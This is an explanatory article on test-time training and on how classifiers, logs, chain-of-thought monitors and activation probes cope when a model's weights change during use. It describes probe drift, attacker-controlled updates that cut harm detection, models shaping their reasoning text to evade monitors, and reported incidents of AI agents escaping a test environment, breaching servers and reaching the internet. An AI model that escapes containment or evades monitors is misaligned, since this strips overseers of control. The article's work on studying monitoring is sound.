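# Monitoring prompts versus monitoring weight changes made at inference time

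## Models that change their weights while they answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public guard against misuse mostly by monitoring text: the user's prompt, the stored conversation, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and the answer. This approach relies on the model staying the same from one request to the next. *Test-time training* changes the model itself during use, sometimes for a single question, so the same prompt can lead to different answers before and after the change. Can text-based safeguards still work under these conditions, or does someone have to check the altered model directly?

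### Weights, context and the gradient step

A model's response depends on its weights, its context and some deliberate randomness. The *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model turns text into a response. The *context* is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, the conversation, documents and its own reasoning. In ordinary use, the context changes but the weights don't. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, notes that this is easy to forget because chat assistants appear to remember their users. The assistant's software keeps notes in a separate database and copies them into the context when needed. Context alone can change behaviour a good deal. For example, a model given a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt can often do the next one,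 which is called *in-context learning*.

Training changes the weights. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this prediction with the token that really comes next. The result is a single number, the *loss*, which is high when the real token had a low probability. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per weight and gives the direction in which the loss would rise fastest. A *gradient step* moves all the trainable weights a small distance the opposite way. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write it as

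W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

where W_{t−1} stands for the weights before the step, ℓ_t for the loss at token t, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula says that the step has to happen before release. Test-time training takes the same step on text that arrives while the model is in use.

A toy example from the same paper shows the effect. It uses a model without *attention*, the component that normally gives a model access to earlier tokens. This model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when predicting the third. In the version with weight updates, the system first predicts the second token from the first, computes the loss, and updates the weights. It then predicts the third token with only the second as input, but using weights that the first token has altered. Over sequences of 128 tokens, the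 model with these updates did almost as well as one with full attention, provided that the researchers had trained its starting weights with such updates in mind. Without that training, the updates helped only slightly.

Updating billions of weights for each user would be expensive, so many methods leave the original weights alone and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *ARCANA*, a system for solving visual puzzles, uses the standard formula, as *ARCANA* (2026) sets it out:

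W′ = W + (α/r) BA

W is an original weight matrix, A and B are two thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank, and α is a scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, and W stays fixed. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which makes adapters convenient for temporary changes.

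### One formula and three questions

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, a study of the security of these methods, cover them all with one expression:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

Here θ is the full set of weights before the update, and θ′ is the full set after it. D is the training data for the update, λ is the settings (learning rate, number of steps and so on), and T is the procedure that turns θ into θ′. The model then answers with θ′. In the standard version, the provider restores θ after one answer.

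Methods differ in what goes into D, in which part of θ moves, and in how long θ′ remains in use.

### What the update learns from

D may consist of worked examples that come with the question. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle comes with two to seven solved examples. The researchers hid the answer to one example, trained the model to produce it from the others, and repeated this for each example. They added flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, for up to 250 training items per puzzle, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle.

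On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters (another word for weights) from 5% to 29%. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation set. The comparison model already had extra training on similar puzzles and had the same examples in its context, so the gain came from changing the weights. Accuracy fell by more than half when the practice material left out the flips, rotations and recolourings. Frontier models have long since passed these scores, but the technique is still used. *ARCANA*, which works on a later and harder version of the benchmark, trains an adapter for 50 steps before the rest of its procedure begins.

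Other methods need nothing beyond the prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train an adapter to lower the model's *perplexity* on incoming questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text; it is the exponential of the average loss per token. Prompts with high perplexity count for more in the update, since these have the most to teach. It isn't obvious that predicting the wording of a question better should improve the answer, and the paper offers an approximation for small steps:

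log P_θ′(y|x) ≈ log P_θ(y|x) + η ⟨∇ log P_θ(x), ∇ log P_θ(y|x)⟩

The left side is the log-probability of the correct answer y to question x after the update. It rises if the term in angle brackets is positive, that is, if the weight changes that make the question more probable also tend to make the answer more probable. The update changes the model's answers even though D here contains no answers. Hu and colleagues measured this term on 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs and found it non-negative in 98.75% of them. On a benchmark they built, they report gains of at least 20% over the unmodified model on specialist subjects.

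The model's own output can also serve as D. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more probable. The reward normally requires a known correct answer. TTRL instead samples 64 responses to each question, treats the most frequent final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that agrees with it and 0 to the rest. Without any supplied solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. But the same model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME.

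The majority answer can be wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote in the next round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes: the model may be most likely to produce the wrong answer, or the wrong answer may win only because the sample was small and unrepresentative. Some tasks allow an external check. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to one hard problem at a time, such as writing faster code for a graphics chip, and scores each attempt by measuring it. The method needs only one excellent solution, and the changed model is a means of finding it.

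### Which weights change

An adapter stores the change separately from the original weights, while Zuo and colleagues overwrite the model's parameters as a whole. Other methods change only certain designated layers of the existing model, mostly to handle long texts.

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it needs more computation per token as a text gets longer. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to the latest 8,000 tokens and store what came before in the weights. After every 1,000 tokens, their model takes a gradient step on them. This changes only the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. A second, fixed MLP beside each of these layers preserves what the model learned in training. With three billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than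 one with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast.

The method did not help the model quote from a text. When the researchers hid a long random identifier in 128,000 tokens of other text, a model with full attention retrieved it 64% of the time. Their method retrieved it 3% of the time, no better than a model with the same short attention window and no weight updates (5%). The weights keep something useful about a text, but evidently not its wording. Once the model has generated 1,000 tokens, it also takes a gradient step on those, so in a long answer D includes the earlier part of the answer.

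That design requires training a model for the purpose from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, fit updates into existing models by changing only the last matrix of each chosen MLP. The model processes a chunk of text with the current matrix and then applies

W_new = W_old + η V̂ᵀZ

where Z is the layer's internal activity on the chunk and V̂ is a target computed from nearby tokens, including the ones that follow. This is still a gradient step; their choice of loss makes the gradient collapse into a simple product. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, the method lifted a four-billion-parameter model from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, with a small loss at 4,000. The authors call it a "drop-in" enhancement, which is true of the architecture, but the model first went through further training on some 35 billion tokens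 (as did the baseline). *Select-TTT* (2026) develops the idea further by making the updates depend on the query.

### How long the change lasts

A *one-answer update* disappears once the model has answered. The ARC adapters come close, since each is used for a single puzzle. Feng, Luo and colleagues restore the original matrix at the end of each document so that nothing carries over to the next.

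A *session update* persists through the later turns of a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines a version based on the perplexity method. The model answers query q_t with its current adapter, φ_{t−1}, then computes a new one, φ_t = U(φ_{t−1}, q_t), where U is the update rule. At the twelfth turn, the adapter therefore carries the accumulated effect of the eleven earlier queries. The service discards the adapter when the session ends.

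Some updates have no such end point. Hu and colleagues carry their adapter from one batch of questions to the next. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) keep one for as long as an *agent* (a model that acts through tools over many steps) works in the same environment, such as a single code repository. A retained update may also affect the model's performance well beyond the questions that produced it. After Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one benchmark, its scores on the others also rose.

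| Method | Learns from | Changes | Lasts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | supplied examples | adapter | one puzzle |
| Hu and colleagues | prompts | adapter | a stream of questions |
| Zuo and colleagues | the model's own samples | the model's parameters as a whole | a whole set of questions |
| Tandon and colleagues | context, including generated text | MLP layers in the last quarter | one text |
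| Feng, Luo and colleagues | context | last matrix of chosen MLPs | one document |
| Feng, Qu and colleagues | the user's queries | adapter | one session |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | the agent's attempts and their results | adapter | a deployment |

### How far this is in commercial use

In May 2026 Antonelli and colleagues found no dedicated service for test-time training. They used Tinker, a commercial service for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* also relied on Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on request and lets the customer choose the learning rate, the rank and the number of steps. Google's Vertex AI platform also offers LoRA for its Gemini models, according to Transformer. Customers normally use such services to prepare a model ahead of time. But training an adapter on one question, asking that question and then discarding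 the adapter amounts to test-time training, so the lack of a dedicated service is less of a barrier than it sounds.

By contrast, Transformer describes the weights of frontier models as frozen once deployed. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, calls this a waste because laboratories use an estimated 30 to 50% of their computing power to answer users, and none of that work currently improves the model. The essay also presents the opposing view that a long enough context would make weight updates unnecessary.

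So far, context appears to improve performance more than weight updates do. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four environments. Keeping past attempts in the context raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning brought it to 51.6%. This was one small model, and the gain from weight updates may differ at another scale, but two points give a provider little reason to hurry to adopt them. The industry is still interested. Researchers at ByteDance, NVIDIA and Apple worked on the methods above, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that learning during deployment would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. For now, the evidence on safety comes from laboratory set-ups. Feng, Qu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, had to build their own chat service from openly available models.

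If the update on such a service learns from the current prompt alone, a classifier that reads the prompt receives all of D. In a session update, D is spread over the earlier turns, and in majority-vote training it includes dozens of sampled responses that no user reads. In both cases, the classifier receives all of D only if the provider sends it this additional text. Even then, it does not receive the updated weights θ′, which appear in no transcript. Is D enough to tell how a model with weights θ′ will behave, or does someone have to examine θ′ itself?

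## What safeguards that read text can see

Whether D is enough depends partly on what input a provider's existing safeguards receive and which weights they run. Changing the guarded model's weights also changes any safeguard that relies on that model's own computation, but not a classifier that is a separate model. Large providers now combine both kinds.

### Classifiers for prompts and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting dangerous information from its Claude models. Language models generate training examples from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible kinds of content, and the developers train two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block a request before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop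 it partway.

Each classifier reads only half of the exchange, and some answers are hard to judge without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the prompt first and then the growing answer together with the prompt. They tested both designs by inviting people to look for *universal jailbreaks*, prompting strategies that defeat a safeguard on most questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of these questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

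Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The older design's rate would produce about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could be due to chance. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation.

The two designs guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little because the strength of the classifier largely determines how hard the system is to break. If they are right, a separate classifier should still work if the model it guards changes somewhat. But Anthropic had trained both models to refuse harmful requests, and a weight update may weaken that training.

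Anthropic's final version also uses a probe, a type of safeguard explained below. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of queries, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with the 0.38% reported for the original system. But their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

An input classifier estimates danger from the request, and relies on the model answering harmless-looking prompts as harmlessly as it did when the developers tested it. An output classifier depends less on the model staying the same, because it reads the model's answers regardless of which weights produced them. But it covers only the subjects its developers trained it on, and its alarm threshold depends on the kind of text it usually receives. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues set the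 threshold on an external model's score by *risk control*, a statistical method for keeping an error rate under a chosen limit. The limit holds for text that resembles the text used to set the threshold. If an update changes how the monitored model writes, the error rate can drift even though the external model hasn't changed.

### Logs and the stored conversation

Logs can be used after an incident. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on those tests, but it later replayed its records through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped,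 more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

The replay needed only the recorded activity. Reproducing the agents' behaviour would also require the weights that produced it. Determining what a log must contain to reconstruct a weight update is a separate problem.

*Context inspection* means reading all the text available to the model when it answered, instead of only the latest message. This can reveal a user's intent when no single message does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes such conversations about self-harm and violence. OpenAI also uses a safeguard called *safety context*, which combines warning signs from several conversations.

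OpenAI gives a reviewer model the same context that an agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, for some workloads the model reviews the agent's actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room in its context. A summary can leave things out, but an inspector can compare it with the stored original.

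Context inspection depends on everything that shaped the answer being in the context. This is not the case in the long-text method of Tandon and colleagues, which is designed so that text beyond the attention window influences the answer only through the weights. An inspector with the full stored text can still read the older passages, but can't tell from them what the model retained.

### Written reasoning

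Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text for signs of deception or sabotage. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for this in a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and give two reasons why it can work. On sufficiently hard tasks, a model needs the written text as working memory, so its plans have to pass through it. On easier tasks, models often write down their intentions anyway. Further training can change this habit, and the paper calls the opportunity for monitoring fragile for reasons like this.

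OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's *monitorability*, roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, lists, from the system card, the three monitors OpenAI uses to measure this. One receives the inputs and reasoning, another receives the inputs, outputs and tool use, and the full-context monitor receives both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI uses the full-context approach for Astra in production. Even full-context monitorability was lower for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths, according to a passage of the system card in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

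OpenAI also tested how well its models can control what they write in their reasoning. According to the card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7% when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. A model with little control over its reasoning text probably can't keep much out of it.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and it reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, an unchanged monitor can catch less when the model producing the text changes, so a provider has to measure monitorability again when the weights change. The step from Sol to Astra, however, was far larger than a few gradient steps on an adapter.

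Some information about a model's behaviour may be hard to find in its reasoning. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues assembled nine tasks on which a language model reading the reasoning falls short. In one, the monitor had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The correct answer was yes in half the cases, but on unfamiliar data, monitors based on GPT-5.2 predicted a stop at least 93% of the time and did worse than chance.

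Classifiers that read Qwen's internal activity did much better, with an AUC above 0.90. AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simpler classifiers beat the language-model monitors on six of the nine tasks. One of the best was a word-frequency classifier that reads only the text, so part of the advantage must come from training on labelled examples of the task rather than from access to the model's internals.

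### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from text to answer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(wᵀa + b)

where a is the list of activity values, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p reaches a threshold, the probe raises a flag. It can do this on the prompt, before any answer exists, or at every token of the answer.

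Probes are attractive because the model has already done nearly all the computation they need. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The team had not yet tested its probes against people trying to defeat them.

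Anthropic's 2026 system did face such people, for an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. In this system, a probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these cases the final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

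where each z is a classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability. The combination works better than either part, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement, according to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, but its probe reads only the input and uses a single middle layer. The digest adds that neither company's system addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade the probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) refines the probe itself by adding terms to its formula. The system computes these terms only when the simple version gives an unclear result.

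All these designs fit w to the activity of one set of weights. After an update, the same prompt produces different activity, and the old w may no longer suit it. Tiny numerical differences do little harm if the weights themselves don't change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the rounding differences from running the same weights with another batch size or precision flipped fewer than one in a thousand probe verdicts at the prompt.

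### How well probes survive an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models with two and seven billion parameters, froze them, changed the models and tested the probes again. The probes covered harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

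| Change to the model | Big drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantized model | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The adapter row is the most relevant to test-time training. Results also varied with what the probes were detecting. Across all the changes, probes for personal data showed a big drop in 57% of tests, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate unsafe requests from similar but safe ones in 8%.

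The information usually survives in the updated model, but in a form that the old probe misreads. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair the old probe without labelled data. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix M that maps the new activity a′ back to the old, and gives the old probe Ma′ instead of a′. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a case counted as repaired once it had regained half the lost AUC or risen above 0.70. Each update needs its own M, which is little work for a model that changes a few times a year, but a service that trains an adapter for every question would have to fit a new M each time.

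A probe can have a good AUC and still have a badly placed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated public version. Across the 18 combinations of update and data in their main results, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but more of the harmless ones cross the threshold.

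None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria, so the two studies also differ on how much damage to expect. Duan pooled results from six layers and used adapters trained for the experiment, while Shire and Kim chose one layer per probe and used released models. Shire and Kim also cite a concurrent study in which updates moved the threshold less when the model had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Test-time training often starts from a post-trained model.

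Most of the errors in Shire and Kim's study were false alarms, which cost money and annoy users but let no harmful prompts through. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts removed the false alarms in the first nine combinations. Malicious updates were harder to catch. In three of five attempts, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering either of two routine checks, though a test on labelled harmful prompts exposed the reduction. This attacker produced the new weights directly, whereas a user of a test-time training service supplies only text and so has less control.

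The amount of training matters too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. *ARCANA* uses far fewer steps, only 50, but updates that a service keeps can accumulate. The training objective also matters. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to lower a probe's score. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists, so the method refits its probes as the model changes. None of these experiments used updates made for a single query, so they give good reason to expect some drift but don't show how much.

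### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI described its expanded internal monitoring on 29 October 2026. The bottom layer consists of probes set to flag generously. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour. In that layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events from the full history and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records, which don't depend on the model's account of what it did, before deciding whether to alert a person.

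Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could equally mean that they raise many false alarms or that they can't keep up with the constant weight changes during reinforcement learning. The second explanation fits Codex traffic less well, because that traffic doesn't involve training in the same way.

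In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If training runs already bypassed the probes at that point, a monitor reading text caught a model whose weights were changing. That is encouraging, but it is a single case and the misbehaviour involved a visible action. If test-time training updates the weights for only one answer, the weights that produced the behaviour may no longer exist by the time a person opens the alert.

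### Separate weights and shared weights

Updating the guarded model doesn't change Haiku-based classifiers or reviewer models, because they have their own weights. The text they receive may change after the update, but they evaluate it by the same standard. A probe also has its own parameters, w and b, but it depends on activations that the updated weights produce.

Several other safeguards share the guarded model's weights more fully. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried asking the guarded model whether a prompt was a request for harmful information. They also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which did about as well as a separate model a quarter of the guarded model's size. In both cases, an update to the earlier layers would change the computation that produces the verdict.

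A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests lies entirely in its weights. OpenAI tests Astra's refusals without the production classifiers and notes that this measures only one layer of its protection. The score applies only to the weights tested, and Shire and Kim point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. They also cite a study of compressed models in which a probe's ability to recognise harmful requests did not guarantee that the model would still refuse them.

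When safeguards are combined, one that doesn't use the model's activations can still depend on one that does. In Anthropic's system, the separate classifier receives only what the probe passes on. If a weight update lowered the probe's scores, the classifier would still work, but it would not receive some of the exchanges it should judge. OpenAI's random 5% sample reduces this risk for behaviour that recurs, but would usually miss a single bad answer.

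With adapters, a provider can partly solve this problem by running the prompt through the original weights alone and applying the probe or self-check there. The safeguard then works as its developers tested it, but this requires a second pass. The safeguard also examines the original model's response to the prompt, while the model with the adapter gives the answer.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What an update does to it |
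|---|---|---|
| Input classifier (separate model) | the prompt, before the answer | leaves it unchanged, but the model may respond differently to the same prompt |
| Output or exchange classifier (separate model) | the answer as it appears, with or without the prompt | leaves it unchanged; its error rate may shift if the model writes differently |
| Log | stored text and actions, after the event | leaves it unchanged; the new weights are missing unless the provider saves them |
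| Context inspection | everything in the model's context | leaves the inspector unchanged; influence stored in the weights is outside the context |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | reasoning, often with actions | leaves a separate monitor unchanged, but may change what the model writes down |
| Probe | internal activity | changes its input; the probe or its threshold may need refitting |
| Self-check | the prompt or answer, using the guarded model | changes the model that makes the judgement |
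| Trained refusal | the model's whole context | changes the weights that produce the refusal |

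## The argument that weight changes escape those safeguards

A *text safeguard* here means any safeguard whose input is text, such as a classifier for prompts or answers, a log, or a monitor of written reasoning. After a weight update, a separate classifier still applies the same standard to the same text. The argument against relying on it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The provider validated the text safeguard with a model whose weights were fixed.
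2. An update changes how the model answers the same text.
3. The change leaves no readable trace in the text.
4. So the safeguard can pass behaviour that the provider meant it to stop.

Premise 1 describes normal practice. A column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, notes that developers evaluate safety before release because the weights stay the same afterwards. The column overstates the problem when it concludes that current methods would be helpless against abilities a model acquires in use, since classifiers and monitors also run during use. But the developers of these tools set the thresholds and measured the error rates with particular models, and those measurements are the reason for trusting the tools.

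The conclusion is only about what can happen. If the premises are true, a provider can no longer use the old test results to judge how well its system works, but the system might do just as well on a new test. Some updates might even make a model refuse more often.

### Three meanings of "escape"

A weight change can escape a safeguard in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The change may be *unrecorded*. If a service trains an adapter for one question, answers with it and then deletes it, the transcript is complete, but the weights that produced the answer no longer exist. The service could save the adapter, but that takes storage. At two bytes per number, the rank 8 adapter for a single matrix described earlier takes up 131 kilobytes. An adapter for 128 such matrices would take up about 17 megabytes, so a service that trained and saved one for each of a million questions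 a day would need about 17 terabytes of new storage daily.

A saved change may still be unreadable. The adapter in this example consists of about 8.4 million numbers. A text classifier can't take them as input, and a person reading them couldn't tell how the model will answer a question about explosives.

The effect of a weight change may also be *unforeseen*. Someone can read and understand all the training text D and still fail to predict how it will affect the model's answers on another subject, so better records don't solve this problem.

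Premise 3 doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the provider stores D, the text contains a trace of the change, but a reader may not be able to tell from D what the change will do.

### A toy case

A model with two weights is enough to show an unforeseen effect. Let the probability that it refuses a request be

P(refuse) = σ(w·x)

where σ, as in the formula for a probe, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The first entry of x is 1 if the request mentions a toxic substance, and the second is 1 if it expresses a wish to hurt someone. The weights start at w = (1, 1). A harmful request has both features, so w·x = 2 and the model refuses it 88% of the time.

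A question about storing bleach safely has only the first feature, x = (1, 0). The model refuses it 73% of the time, which is far too often, and a service that learns from its users might reasonably try to correct this. The loss for failing to comply is −log(1 − σ(w·x)), and its gradient is σ(w·x)·x, or (0.73, 0). One gradient step with a learning rate of 2 gives

w = (1, 1) − 2 × (0.73, 0) = (−0.46, 1)

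The model now refuses the bleach question only 39% of the time, as intended. But the update also lowered w·x for the harmful request to 0.54 and the refusal rate to 63%, even though it contained no text about hurting anyone.

| Request | x | Refused before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about storing bleach | (1, 0) | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Request to hurt someone with a toxic substance | (1, 1) | 88% | 63% | 44% |
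| Request to hurt someone, no substance named | (0, 1) | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The effect spreads to the second request but not the third because only the second shares a feature with the bleach question. This is easy to predict with two labelled features, but a real model represents text with thousands of learned features, few of which have names. To predict how far an update will spread, a reader would have to know which topics the model treats as similar, and the wording of the training text may give little indication of that.

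Nothing in the bleach question would lead an input classifier to block it. The classifier gives a later harmful request the same score it would have given before the update, because the request hasn't changed. If the classifier already let some requests of this kind through and the model refused them, the model now answers more of them.

The numbers mean little, because a learning rate of 2 is very large for a model with two weights, and safety training gives a real model many overlapping reasons to refuse. Measurements of how updates affect refusal come from experiments on real models.

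### Classifiers that read the answer

A provider that also screens answers can object to premise 1. If an update makes the model comply with a harmful request, the harmful content appears in the answer, and a separate output classifier is about as likely to catch it as it was before the update. This objection applies to any harm contained in a single answer, provided the classifier covers that subject.

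Even then, more harm may get through. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful answers. Before the update in the toy case, 100 harmful requests produce about 12 harmful answers, of which 0.6 on average reach the user. After the update, they produce about 37, of which 1.8 reach the user. The classifier's catch rate hasn't changed, but three times as many harmful answers get past it, so the provider needs a new estimate of how many the whole system lets through.

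Other harms don't show in any single answer. An assistant might recommend one of two equally good products half the time, then 60% of the time after an update. Each recommendation would be acceptable by itself, and an auditor would need about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift with an ordinary significance test. If the service uses one-answer updates, each set of weights produces only one answer. The auditor could pool answers from many updates, but if only one update in ten causes the bias, the average would rise from 50% to just 51%, and the test would need nearly 20,000 answers.

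The same difficulty applies to agents' actions. If a coding agent stops testing its work before handing it in, the code it submits may look no different from before. To notice the change, a monitor has to compare many complete records of the agent's activity. Tools that use more than a single answer, such as OpenAI's safety context and investigating agents, reduce this difficulty, but they too work best when the behaviour lasts long enough to form a pattern.

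### Context changes behaviour too

Premise 2 is also true of ordinary prompts. A few solved examples in the context change how a model answers the next question, and they do so through internal activity that no text safeguard monitors. If a weight update does the same thing by other means, the argument proves too much, because it would count equally against in-context learning, which providers already accept.

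For a simplified kind of attention, the two routes are exactly the same calculation. In attention, every earlier token supplies a *key* k, which describes what the token has to offer, and a *value* v, which is the information it passes on. The current token supplies a *query* q. *Linear attention* multiplies the query by each key and adds up the values in proportion:

output = Σ (kᵢ·q) vᵢ

If two earlier tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 2 and 3, the query (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each key, so the output is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5.

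Now replace the attention with a small linear model that has weights W, and train it to return the value 2 for the first key and 3 for the second. The loss is ½ Σ (vᵢ − W·kᵢ)². Starting from W = (0, 0), the gradient is −Σ vᵢkᵢ, and one step with a learning rate of 1 gives

W = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

For the query (1, 1), W·q is also 5. The results agree for every other query because Σ (kᵢ·q)vᵢ and (Σ vᵢkᵢ)·q are the same sum with the brackets moved. The second calculation turns the examples into weights instead of keeping them in the context.

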